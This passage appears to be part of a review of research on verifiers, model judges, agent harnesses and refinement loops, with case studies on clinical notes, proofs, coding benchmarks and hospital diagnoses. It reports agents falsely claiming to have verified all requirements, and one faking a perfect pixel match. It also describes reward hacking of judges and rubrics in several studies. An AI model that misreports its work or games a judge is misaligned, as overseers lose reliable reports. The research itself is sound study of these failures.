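Kang and colleagues used examples from larger models to train the small model to check solutions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the example tool checks, and a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model supplied examples of reasoning scores. Without this training, small models struggled to verify solutions. Still, the pipeline needs the larger models only during training, whereas the Optum pipeline calls its large judge for every note.

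The tool helps because small models calculate unreliably. In a preliminary experiment, the one-billion-parameter model became worse at checking calculations as they involved more three-digit numbers, and letting it run code largely solved the problem. The paper also argues theoretically that if a model must learn from examples whether *a* + *b* = *c* for numbers below *M*, the information it must memorise grows in proportion to *M*³, because there are about 2*M*³ combinations of the three numbers. For numbers up to 999, that is about two billion combinations, none of which a model with a calculator has to memorise. However, the argument treats every sum as a separate fact, and a model that had learned the method of addition would not need to memorise them either.

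On MATH500, the tool check helped most in algebra, number theory and counting problems, and it lowered the score in geometry. It improved scores at the middle difficulty levels and lowered them at the highest, possibly because the check sometimes discards a correct solution that the pipeline cannot recover, and a hard problem may have had only one.

A verifier with one billion parameters did better with the tool check than one with eight billion parameters did without it. Adding the tool check also raised the larger verifier's score, but by less than the smaller one's.

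Outside mathematics, the gain depended on the reference material. For multiple-choice questions from several academic subjects, Kang and colleagues replaced the interpreter with a search that returned three Wikipedia documents. The results were uneven but improved considerably when GPT-4o wrote a suitable document for each question. Medicine and law are closer to this case than to arithmetic.

### A loop of writing, checking and repairing

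*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that repairs solutions, whereas T1 only selects among finished ones. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs.

The model first writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with different instructions, then checks the proof step by step and lists its faults, separating errors from steps that lack justification. The model revises the proof using this list, and the check repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row and starts again if serious faults persist through about ten rounds.

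Requiring five passes makes the gate strict, but less strict than five independent checks would, because the same model checks the proof each time.

With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from 2025. Without it, they scored between 21% and 38%, even with the best of 32 attempts selected. More attempts alone therefore do not explain the gain, and the repairs probably account for much of it. Checking and repair can thus add a great deal to a large model, but all three models were among the largest developers' strongest at the time, so the experiment does not show whether a small model would gain as much.

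Developers can also build such a loop into a model during training. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek trained a model judge to grade proofs by a rubric, with a second judge to check the first one's findings. The grades served as rewards for a generator that learned to find and repair faults in its own proofs. The generator reached gold-medal level on the same olympiad. If newer models learn to check and repair their own work during training, outside pipelines will improve their results less.

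### Choosing the best of several attempts

An agent may type commands for hours before it finishes a task, leaving a record much longer than a proof. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how to check such records. A generator attempts each task several times, and a model judge picks the attempt to submit. Like OpenAI's 2021 verifier, the system ranks attempts but never rejects them all.

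Judges often give two attempts the same score. In one pass over pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, an ordinary judge tied 27% of the pairs. The researchers therefore average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns it before writing a score. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another attempt 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge would give both a 5, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second attempt wins.

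The full formula for the score of an attempt *τ* at a task *x* is

*R*(*x*, *τ*) = (1 / *CK*) × Σ *p*(*v* | *x*, *c*, *τ*) × *φ*(*v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the judge gives score *v* to the attempt on criterion *c*, and *φ*(*v*) is the score's numerical value. The sum runs over *G* possible scores, *K* repeated readings and *C* criteria.

Adjusting these three quantities can improve the judge. The table shows how often the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, where guessing would give 50%.

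| Lever | Change | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores (*G*) | From 1 to 20 | 73.1% to 77.5% |
| Repeated readings (*K*) | From 1 to 16 | 74.7% to 77.5% |
| Criteria (*C*) | From one to three | 75.2–76.4% to 78.3% |

A finer scale stops small differences from disappearing in rounding, but it gives the judge no new information about the attempt. Repeated readings average out random variation but leave any consistent bias in place. The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right format and whether its logs contain errors. Even with all three, the judge ranked more than one pair in five wrongly.

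One task, rewriting a slow database query to run faster and return the same result, shows how the method changes the judge's mistakes. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. In the failed one, the agent never made this comparison on the real database. Over 100 readings, the ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With 20 possible scores and no ties, the new method preferred the successful attempt 77 times and the failed one 23 times.

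This is an improvement for a system that has to submit an attempt, since breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would select the right one about 56 times. The ordinary judge might be better for a pipeline in a hospital, because it never ranked the wrong attempt higher and a tie could signal the need to ask a person.

To choose among many attempts, the system compares them in pairs. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, then compares every attempt with the few that did best. For 20 attempts and four leaders, this takes 90 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

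In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, chose among them. A second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to repair. The system chose among three attempts, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The ceiling is the score of a judge that always picks a successful attempt if there is one.

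| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Chosen by the judge | Ceiling | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The rise from 83.1% to 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 amounts to three more of its 89 tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, always using Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored 76.8%, 1.4 points less than using the judge. The method also raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3% on tasks in a simulated health-record system.

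An earlier version of the system had a similar effect with another generator, Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported on the project's website that it had raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 81.8% to 86.4%.

The 86.5% result exceeded every score on the public leaderboard, including 82.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But GPT-5.5's average single attempt already scored higher than Mythos, so checking did not cause it to rank above Mythos. Another team's harness raised GPT-5.5's score to 84.7%, a gain about half as large as the one from choosing among five attempts.

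This experiment paired a large generator with a small judge, the reverse of the Optum pipeline. It therefore shows that a small model can usefully check a stronger one. It does not show whether checks can make a small generator competitive, which the team examined next.

### A cheap model that checks itself

In an August 2026 follow-up, the LLM-as-a-Verifier team used DeepSeek V4 Flash both to generate attempts and to judge them. Checking its own attempts raised the model's success rate from 79% to 88%, higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about an eleventh of the cost.

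Two conditions determine what this result implies about model size, and the first is how many attempts the larger model had. Benchmark scores normally reflect one attempt per task. If Fable 5's score does too, the comparison is between a system whose answers were checked and a model whose answers were not. With the same checking, Fable 5 might well improve too, since GPT-5.5 gained 3.4 points when a judge chose among its attempts.

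The other condition is V4 Flash's size, which Falcon Internet's *deepseek v4 flash 0731 post training beats scale* gives as 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion used for each token. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights fill 284 gigabytes of memory, too much for the consumer devices in NVIDIA's definition of a small model. Anthropic has not published the size of Fable 5, so it is safest to say only that a cheaper model overtook a more expensive one.

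Much of the saving comes from the model's price. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts the cost of V4 Flash at 3 cents per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the models that score higher on the index, including Fable 5, cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. Before any checks, V4 Flash is at least 13 times cheaper than these models. Extra attempts and comparisons use up part of that advantage but produce more right answers. The index's tasks differ from those in the experiments, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much of the saving comes from the model's price.

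Retraining had already improved the same model more than self-checking did. According to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Flash in April 2026 and a retrained version with the same architecture at the end of July. In DeepSeek's own tests, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 61.8% to 82.7%, compared with 72.1% for the preview of the larger V4 Pro. This gain of about 21 points is more than twice the nine points from self-checking, although the two measurements used different harnesses. Neither retraining nor self-checking required more parameters or an outside check.

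In *GVS5H*, by slee-persis, five copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, together matched Claude Fable 5 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at a fifth of the price. The system can run on a single graphics processor, so it is closer than V4 Flash to what most people would call small. This result also compares the combined work of several models with that of one.

### Whether the gain lasts as models improve

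The software around a model, called its harness, can matter almost as much as the choice of model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst harnesses were 19.4 points apart when the model was held fixed, and the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart when the harness was held fixed.

Better models gained less from a good harness. The researchers compared several harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one that does little more than pass the model's commands to the computer. The last column of the table gives each gain as a share of the tasks the model failed with the minimal harness.

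| Harness | Model | Minimal harness | Fuller harness | Gain in points | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 69.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
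| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

Part of the decline occurs because a stronger model fails less often, leaving fewer failures to repair. With OpenHands and SWE-agent, the share of failures repaired also fell by nearly half, so the harnesses themselves had become less useful. With Tools, that share hardly changed between the two Sonnet models.

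The results also follow the same pattern as those on clinical notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands scored 66.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the minimal harness scored 64.9%. When both ran in OpenHands, the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored four points higher.

Leaderboard entries come from different teams, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both the minimal harness and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, OpenCode's advantage fell from about six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and raised the strongest model's score by only 0.6 points, or two tasks.

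Stronger models benefited more from OpenCode on more open-ended work. ProgramBench requires an agent to rebuild a whole program from scratch, and GitTaskBench consists of varied tasks that involve existing code. On these benchmarks, weak models gained little or nothing, and only the more capable ones used OpenCode well. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models on repair tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would make a harness less necessary for such tasks. Hu and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the gains might differ in normal use.

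In these results, a harness seems to help most when the task is just beyond what the model can manage alone. As models improve, the tasks where a harness helps most become harder, so the results do not support a simple rule that harnesses matter less for better models. A small model may be unable to use the harness at all on those harder tasks.

### When the harness changes the ranking

A harness that works well for one model can work poorly for another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude and GPT in their vendors' own harnesses, for 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows how many of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each model solved. DSH is DeepSeek's harness, PI is a lean harness with four tools, and openJiuwen is an open framework.

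| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Opus 5 solved five more tasks than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 19 fewer in PI. The study counted one run per task, so chance could explain the gap of five but is unlikely to explain the gap of 19. Neither model did best in its own vendor's harness. Claude solved 31 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, fewer than in OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra solved 35 in OpenAI's Codex, fewer than in PI.

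Cost varied just as much. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DSH, where it solved fewer tasks. The harness can therefore determine whether a small or a large model does better in an equal-resource comparison. A fairer test would let each model use the best harness found for it on separate practice tasks, because a shared harness may suit only one of them.

The bottom row of the table shows the limits of what a harness can do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the V4 Pro preview scored 72.1%, within 13 points of Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 4, which leaves out tasks that models already solved reliably, a later release of V4 Pro solved at most six of 63 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved up to 38.

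Choosing among several attempts would not easily close that gap. If V4 Pro succeeds 9.5% of the time on average, it could solve at most 39% of tasks with five attempts at each and a perfect judge. That figure assumes every task is equally hard, and uneven difficulty would lower it. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% with one attempt, which V4 Pro would need ten attempts to match even under these ideal conditions. The imperfect checks that Stroebl and colleagues described would reduce V4 Pro's score further. A cheap model with checks can thus overtake an expensive one on a benchmark that both nearly master and still be far behind on harder tasks.

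### Separating checks from other harness features

Hu and colleagues added features to the minimal harness one at a time to find out what each contributes, and ran two strong models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In each task, the agent receives a working program and has to write new code that behaves the same way. It can run the original on any input and compare the outputs, so it has an exact check throughout.

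| Added feature | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the record of earlier work | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All features together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The helper agents designed for the task gave the largest gain. One studies how the original program behaves, another compares its outputs with those of the new program, and a third reviews the finished work. The last two perform checks, but the experiment added all three together, so the gain from checking alone is unknown. A set of general helpers, including one for writing tests and one for repairing defects, lowered both models' scores. Better file tools, which do no checking, produced more than three-quarters of the gain from the task-specific helpers.

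In two examples, the full harness changed how the agent used its exact check, which was to run the original program. While rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, the agent in the minimal harness ran the original 133 times on minor details and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With a calendar program, the agent in the minimal harness made the opposite mistake. It ran the original only three times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. In the full harness, it made 45 runs and passed 75%. The agent had the same reliable check in both harnesses, but learned more from it when the harness organised the work.

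Li and colleagues found little benefit from asking a model to check its own work. When an agent in openJiuwen is about to finish, the harness sends it a message to go through all the requirements again. Kimi K3 received this message on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. In the pairs of runs the researchers read closely, the message led to extra testing but never changed the outcome.

Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks in openJiuwen, and 35 of those runs ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent said it had verified all the requirements. The agents could not see the grader's criteria, so they made up their own tests and relied on them.

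In one of these tasks, an agent had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi K3 at first reduced the mismatch by making real repairs. It then compared frame 60 from its own model of the console with frame 40 from the design, got a difference of zero and reported a perfect match. After the reminder, it used the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In DSH, the same model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

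Many of the differences between harnesses were unrelated to checking answers. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs never recovered from a command that failed to finish. In one matched pair, Kimi K3 made the same mistake with an image editor in both PI and openJiuwen. PI waited until the task ran out of time, while openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout, and the model then found its mistake and completed the task. OpenHands ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating an action that failed, and in 48 of those, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without its required text.

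Tools, time limits and error messages can make a small or awkward model much more useful, and they may well help more than another judge would. To attribute a gain to checking, a study therefore has to keep them the same and change only the checks.

### The falling price of a given score

Buyers could also save money by waiting for newer models instead of adding checks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls five-fold in about seven and a half months and 11-fold in about 11 months. If a pipeline delivers a large model's score at an eleventh of the cost, a buyer who waited just under a year could expect a similar saving without the pipeline.

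Checks can still be useful despite this trend, because falling model prices make it cheaper both to generate several attempts and to judge them. The new model can become the pipeline's generator, as long as it still makes errors that the checks can catch. A system with a replaceable generator is therefore a safer investment than one that depends on a particular small model's behavior, such as how well it responds to feedback. The system's owner still has to measure how well the checks work after each replacement, because a stronger generator's errors are often harder to catch.

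Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of reaching a fixed score, so the savings benefit users who can accept that score. A law firm that needs 99% accuracy gains little from a cheaper way to reach 90%. Expert time also doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year, so as model prices fall, a growing share of a pipeline's cost will come from the people who write its rules, label its test cases and review what it rejects.

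## Expert-task experiments that change the model and keep the checks

Four results can separate the effect of the checks from that of the model: the scores of a small and a large model, each with and without the same checks. Call the small model's scores S₀ without checks and S₁ with them, and the large model's L₀ and L₁. In the checked-against-unchecked comparison, the small model's lead is

S₁ − L₀ = (S₁ − S₀) − (L₀ − S₀)

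or the small model's gain from the checks minus its original deficit. A small model can therefore come out ahead because the checks are good or because it was never far behind. Knowing S₀ tells these cases apart, and L₁ allows the equal-checks comparison.

The design works only if the checks stay the same when the model changes and if the scores come from something other than the checks. Three studies, on clinical notes, hospital diagnoses and records of solar-cell experiments, come close to meeting both conditions.

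### One gate for two note-writing models

For the Optum study of October 2026, Fatehi and colleagues used a public collection of synthetic doctor-patient conversations, each with a reference note. They trained Gemma-3-4B on 9,250 of these pairs, set the gate's thresholds with another 500, and tested both Gemma and GPT-4.1 on 250. GPT-4.1 received the same instructions but no extra training, so the two generators differ in training as well as size.

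A draft passes only if it meets all four requirements:

| Check | What the judge does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Lists the claims in each section and looks for support in the conversation, ignoring gaps that are normal in note-writing | At least 90% of claims acceptable |
| Completeness | Lists the symptoms, findings, diagnoses, drugs, procedures and vital signs in the conversation and looks for each in the note | At least 90% present |
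| Structure | Gives up to three points each for an assessment that fits the findings, a plan that fits the assessment, and sections that keep to their own material | At least six of nine points |
| Severity | Rates each unsupported claim as minor, moderate or critical | No critical claims |

A note can have substantial faults and still meet these limits. A note with 40 claims can contain four fabricated ones and pass, provided the judge rates none of them as critical. A note can also pass with no points for keeping its sections apart if it gets full marks on the other two structural ratings.

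When a draft fails, the software sends the generator the conversation, the draft and a list of faults in order of severity. It then accepts changes only to the sections that the faults concern. At first, the software assigned every missing procedure to the Plan, but a procedure that a patient mentions has often already happened and belongs in the history. Fatehi and colleagues therefore let the model add a missing procedure to any section except the Assessment.

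A limit of three rounds means one draft and up to two revisions. The table shows the share of the 250 conversations that had a passing note by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| Two | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| Three | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| Four | 79.2% | not run |
| Five | 83.2% | not run |

With three rounds, the small model gains 48.4 points and GPT-4.1 gains 23.6. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that verification helps most where the generator is weakest. That holds for points gained, but the small model also had far more failures to repair. It repaired 121 of 183 (66%), while GPT-4.1 repaired 59 of 63 (94%). The stronger generator made better use of the feedback, much as in the writing tasks of Jiang and colleagues.

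Even so, the checked small model only ties with GPT-4.1's first drafts. In a separate three-round run on the same conversations, it produced 186 passing notes instead of 188. GPT-4.1's 63 initial failures include two conversations about trauma and self-harm that the provider's content filter refused. The small model wrote a passing note for each on its first attempt.

The small model's low starting point may also have little to do with its size. It was trained to imitate the reference notes, most of which fail the gate because they leave out too many facts. On average, the reference notes contain 82.5% of the facts the judge lists, and the small model's first drafts contain about 83%. The requirement to include nearly every fact appears in the feedback but not in the instructions for the first draft. Some of the 48-point gain may therefore come from stating this requirement, and better initial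 instructions might have achieved part of the gain without any checks.

### Where the small model still falls short

The judge's average scores for the final notes show which faults remained after three rounds.

| | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-4.1 | Reference notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 98.4% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Completeness | 95.2% | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| Structure | 77.8% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Critical unsupported claims | 13 | 1 | 10 |

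The small model makes only one more unsupported claim per 125 than GPT-4.1, but the judge rated many more of its unsupported claims as critical. Average factual accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in severity, because it counts a drug nobody mentioned the same as a trivial slip.

Problems with structure contributed to 56% of the small model's rejections, completeness to 47% and factual accuracy to 5%. Fatehi and colleagues describe the main weakness as putting the right facts in the wrong section, which they consider easier to fix than a lack of clinical understanding. Their own loop did not fix it, and the structure score fell from 80.3% to 77.7% over five rounds, even as critical claims dropped from 26 to 6 and completeness rose by 12.7 points.

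The pipeline escalated the small model's 62 rejected cases to GPT-4.1, which produced a passing note for 61. The combined system succeeded on 249 of 250 conversations (99.6%), compared with 246 for GPT-4.1 with the same checks. Two of the three extra successes were the conversations that the content filter had refused, and a difference of three cases could be due to chance.

### Grading with the check that the loop optimises

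The pass rate is both the target of the refinement loop and the study's measure of success. In the earlier invented example, six of the 69 answers that the gate accepted were wrong. If the same gate had also graded the results, it would have counted those six as right, and the accepted answers would have appeared 100% accurate. In the Optum results, any error that the judge misses likewise counts as a success, so the 99.6% shows how often the system eventually satisfies the judge, not how often the note is right.

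The same problem affects the result for escalation. With an independent grader, the errors that the gate misses limit what escalation can achieve. When the gate also does the grading, its miss rate is zero by definition, so that limit disappears. Repeated rounds make the problem worse because the loop stops at the first draft that passes. If the judge's verdicts vary between readings, each revision gives a faulty note another chance to pass.

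A system can still choose the best answer using a flawed score. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct. Errors that favour a certain kind of answer are harmful, because optimisation then produces more of that kind. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

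In an early experiment, Pan, He and colleagues (2024, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*) had a model edit college application essays for five rounds, using scores and advice from a second copy of itself acting as judge. Three people graded every version with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and it was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier exchange.

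The Optum pipeline should be less vulnerable, because its generator and judge are different models and the judge assesses each draft against the conversation. But revision still raised the judge's completeness scores even though it made most notes less similar to the reference note. Of the 183 revised notes, 176 gained completeness according to the judge, by an average of 17.3 points, while 165 scored lower on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.

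ROUGE-L also falls when a note adds a correct fact that the reference note leaves out, so lower similarity does not mean that the notes got worse. Fatehi and colleagues attribute the drift to this difference in thoroughness. The extra facts may help a doctor, or they may make the important ones harder to find.

A training experiment suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, rewarding answers that met a judge's rubric. Three large models then compared its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they chose the original's on 78.4%.

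After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, according to final graders that were also models. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. The Optum gate creates a similar incentive because its completeness check never penalises a note for being too long, although two revisions put far less pressure on a model than training does.

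A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which Fox and colleagues attribute to a clinical documentation vendor, argues that clinicians readily accept paraphrase and inference that a judge with strict instructions may reject. Optum's categories for ordinary note-writing conventions address this problem, but the judge itself assigns claims to them.

### How the Optum researchers defend the gate

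Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows conformity with their own rubric and doesn't prove clinical correctness. They offer two indirect checks. In the first, 99% of the reference notes met the gate's factual requirement and 96% met the structural one, so those thresholds are consistent with the collection, but 66% failed the completeness requirement. In the second, lowering the completeness threshold to the reference notes' average would raise the small model's pass rate from 75.2% to 84.8%, and a very lenient threshold of 70% would raise it to 90.4%. The strict completeness rule therefore explains only some of the small model's failures.

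The reference notes are an imperfect standard, though. The judge found ten critical unsupported claims in nine of them, including a drug that appears nowhere in the conversation.

The other check compares the small model's accepted and rejected notes with the reference notes. The accepted ones are more similar, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.518 against 0.456. Since no part of the loop uses this measure, the result suggests that the gate detects a real difference between the notes. But revision lowers similarity, and all 62 rejected notes had gone through two revisions, while 67 of the 188 accepted notes had gone through none. Some of the difference may therefore come from the revisions. Even if none of it does, the comparison shows only that accepted notes tend to be better than rejected ones. Measuring how many accepted notes contain a dangerous error would require grades from clinicians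 who do not know which system wrote each note.

### What the clinical-note pipeline costs

Each round takes at least 12 calls to the judge: four to list claims, four to check them, one for completeness and three for structure. Every unsupported claim adds a call to classify it. Many of these calls include the whole conversation, so in a typical round the judge reads nearly seven times as much text as the generator does for a first draft. The table shows the cost for all 250 conversations at list prices.

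| | GPT-4.1 with checks | Gemma-3-4B with checks and escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 318 | 608 |
| Writing the notes | $2.50 | $0.73 |
| Checking the notes | $26.78 | $50.31 |
| Total | $29.28 | $51.04 |
| Per note | 11.7 cents | 20.4 cents |

The small model saves $1.77 on writing, but its extra rounds add $23.53 to the cost of checking, so the routed system costs 1.74 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model's computer. They are also partly estimates, because Fatehi and colleagues reconstructed how much text the judge read and assumed that each of its replies had 250 tokens.

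The small model compares even less favorably with GPT-4.1's first drafts. It only matches them, yet its three rounds cost roughly 17 cents a note without escalation. A GPT-4.1 draft costs about 0.7 cents, or about 9 cents with one round of checks to identify the quarter of notes that fail.

Fatehi and colleagues calculate that the routed system would cost 10% less than the large model with checks if the large generator cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the judge cost $1 and $5. This assumes that a cheaper judge would reach the same verdicts, which nobody has tested.

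The paper's case for the small model rests on other advantages. If a hospital runs the model itself, no provider can refuse a conversation, change the model or withdraw it. Privacy is a weaker argument in this experiment because the judge ran on outside servers and received every conversation. The small model was also slower, taking a median of 172 seconds per note compared with 61 for GPT-4.1.

Using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as the large model makes the comparison easier for the small one. Fatehi and colleagues chose it because it was the production model for this task at the time of the study. A newer large model would probably write more first drafts that pass, which would break the tie in the large model's favor.

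The study also didn't test the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a note writer, because model judges tend to favour their own text. That is a good reason not to let it grade itself, but a hospital that already pays for the judge would want to know how well it writes notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer than GPT-4.1, and at its list price a draft as long as GPT-4.1's would cost about 1.2 cents.

Another limitation is that a model wrote the conversations, and they lack much of the confusion of a real consultation. Fatehi and colleagues say the natural next step is to repeat the study with real visits and clinicians' notes.

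### Diagnoses checked against clinical guidelines

A second study, *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), measured an outcome that the checks do not control. It compared an AI agent's diagnoses with those in real hospital records for patients with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). The agent read a patient's history, requested examinations, laboratory tests or scans one at a time, and then named a disease.

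The researchers' checking method, GLEAN, looks up clinical guidelines for the proposed diagnosis and tests whether each step of the agent's work agrees with them. For every step, a model has to answer YES or NO, and the score *s* is the probability of YES as a share of the two. The method converts each score into log odds and adds them up, giving later steps more weight:

*S* = Σ *β*^(*T* − *t*) × log[*s*ₜ / (1 − *s*ₜ)]

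Here *t* is the step number, *T* is the total number of steps, and *β* is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the next one. If three steps score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their log odds are 2.20, 0 and 1.39, and *S* is 0.25 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 0 + 1.39 = 1.94. A score of 0.5 adds nothing, and a lower one counts against the diagnosis. With several guidelines, the method tracks both the average and the lowest score at each step. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known answers, then turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

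In one of the paper's examples, the agent suspects diverticulitis. The patient's history fits the guideline, but the examination shows neither the expected tenderness nor a fever, so the probability drops to 50%. Laboratory results raise it again, and a scan confirms the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN as a way of choosing answers by having each agent attempt every case 16 times and taking the attempt with the highest probability. The table gives the share of cases diagnosed correctly when GLEAN used three guidelines.

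| Agent | One attempt | Most common of 16 | GLEAN's choice of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2% | 69.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.9% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

With GLEAN's checks, the seven-billion-parameter model beats a single answer from the 30-billion model by nearly 18 points. It also beats the larger model's most common answer from 16 attempts, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result. When both models use GLEAN, the larger one leads by only 1.7 points, down from 6.8 without checks. The accuracies are consistent with a test of 500 cases for the smaller model and 300 for the larger one. With so few cases, a 1.7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

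These results support the small model much more strongly than the Optum results do, but the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is larger only in total parameters. It is a mixture of experts that uses about three billion parameters for each token, fewer than the small model uses. It also belongs to a newer generation.

Another complication is that each agent served as its own checker, so the checker changed along with the generator. GPT-4o had only a minor role, extracting the main diagnosis from the agent's text so that the software could look up guidelines. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the checkers and measured how often a right diagnosis scored higher than a wrong one:

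| Checker | Qwen2.5-7B's diagnoses | Qwen3-30B-A3B's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.0% | 93.9% |

The smaller checker does nearly as well as the larger one, especially on the smaller model's diagnoses, so changing the checker probably had little effect on the main comparison.

Most of the checker's ability came from the guidelines. With a single full guideline, the smaller model ranked a right diagnosis above a wrong one 86% of the time. This fell to 76% with only the guideline's abstract and 63% with an empty page. The result fits Farrow and colleagues' finding that a weaker judge can do well when given the medical facts. But only the checker received the guidelines. An agent that read them while it worked might have made some of the same gains without a check, but the study did not test this.

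Choosing among more attempts helps only if the checker is good enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. In Zhang and colleagues' results for the larger agent, for example, accuracy fell from 67.4% with four attempts to 62.0% with 16 when the model checked whether its observations fitted the diagnosis without using any guideline. With GLEAN and three guidelines, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.3%.

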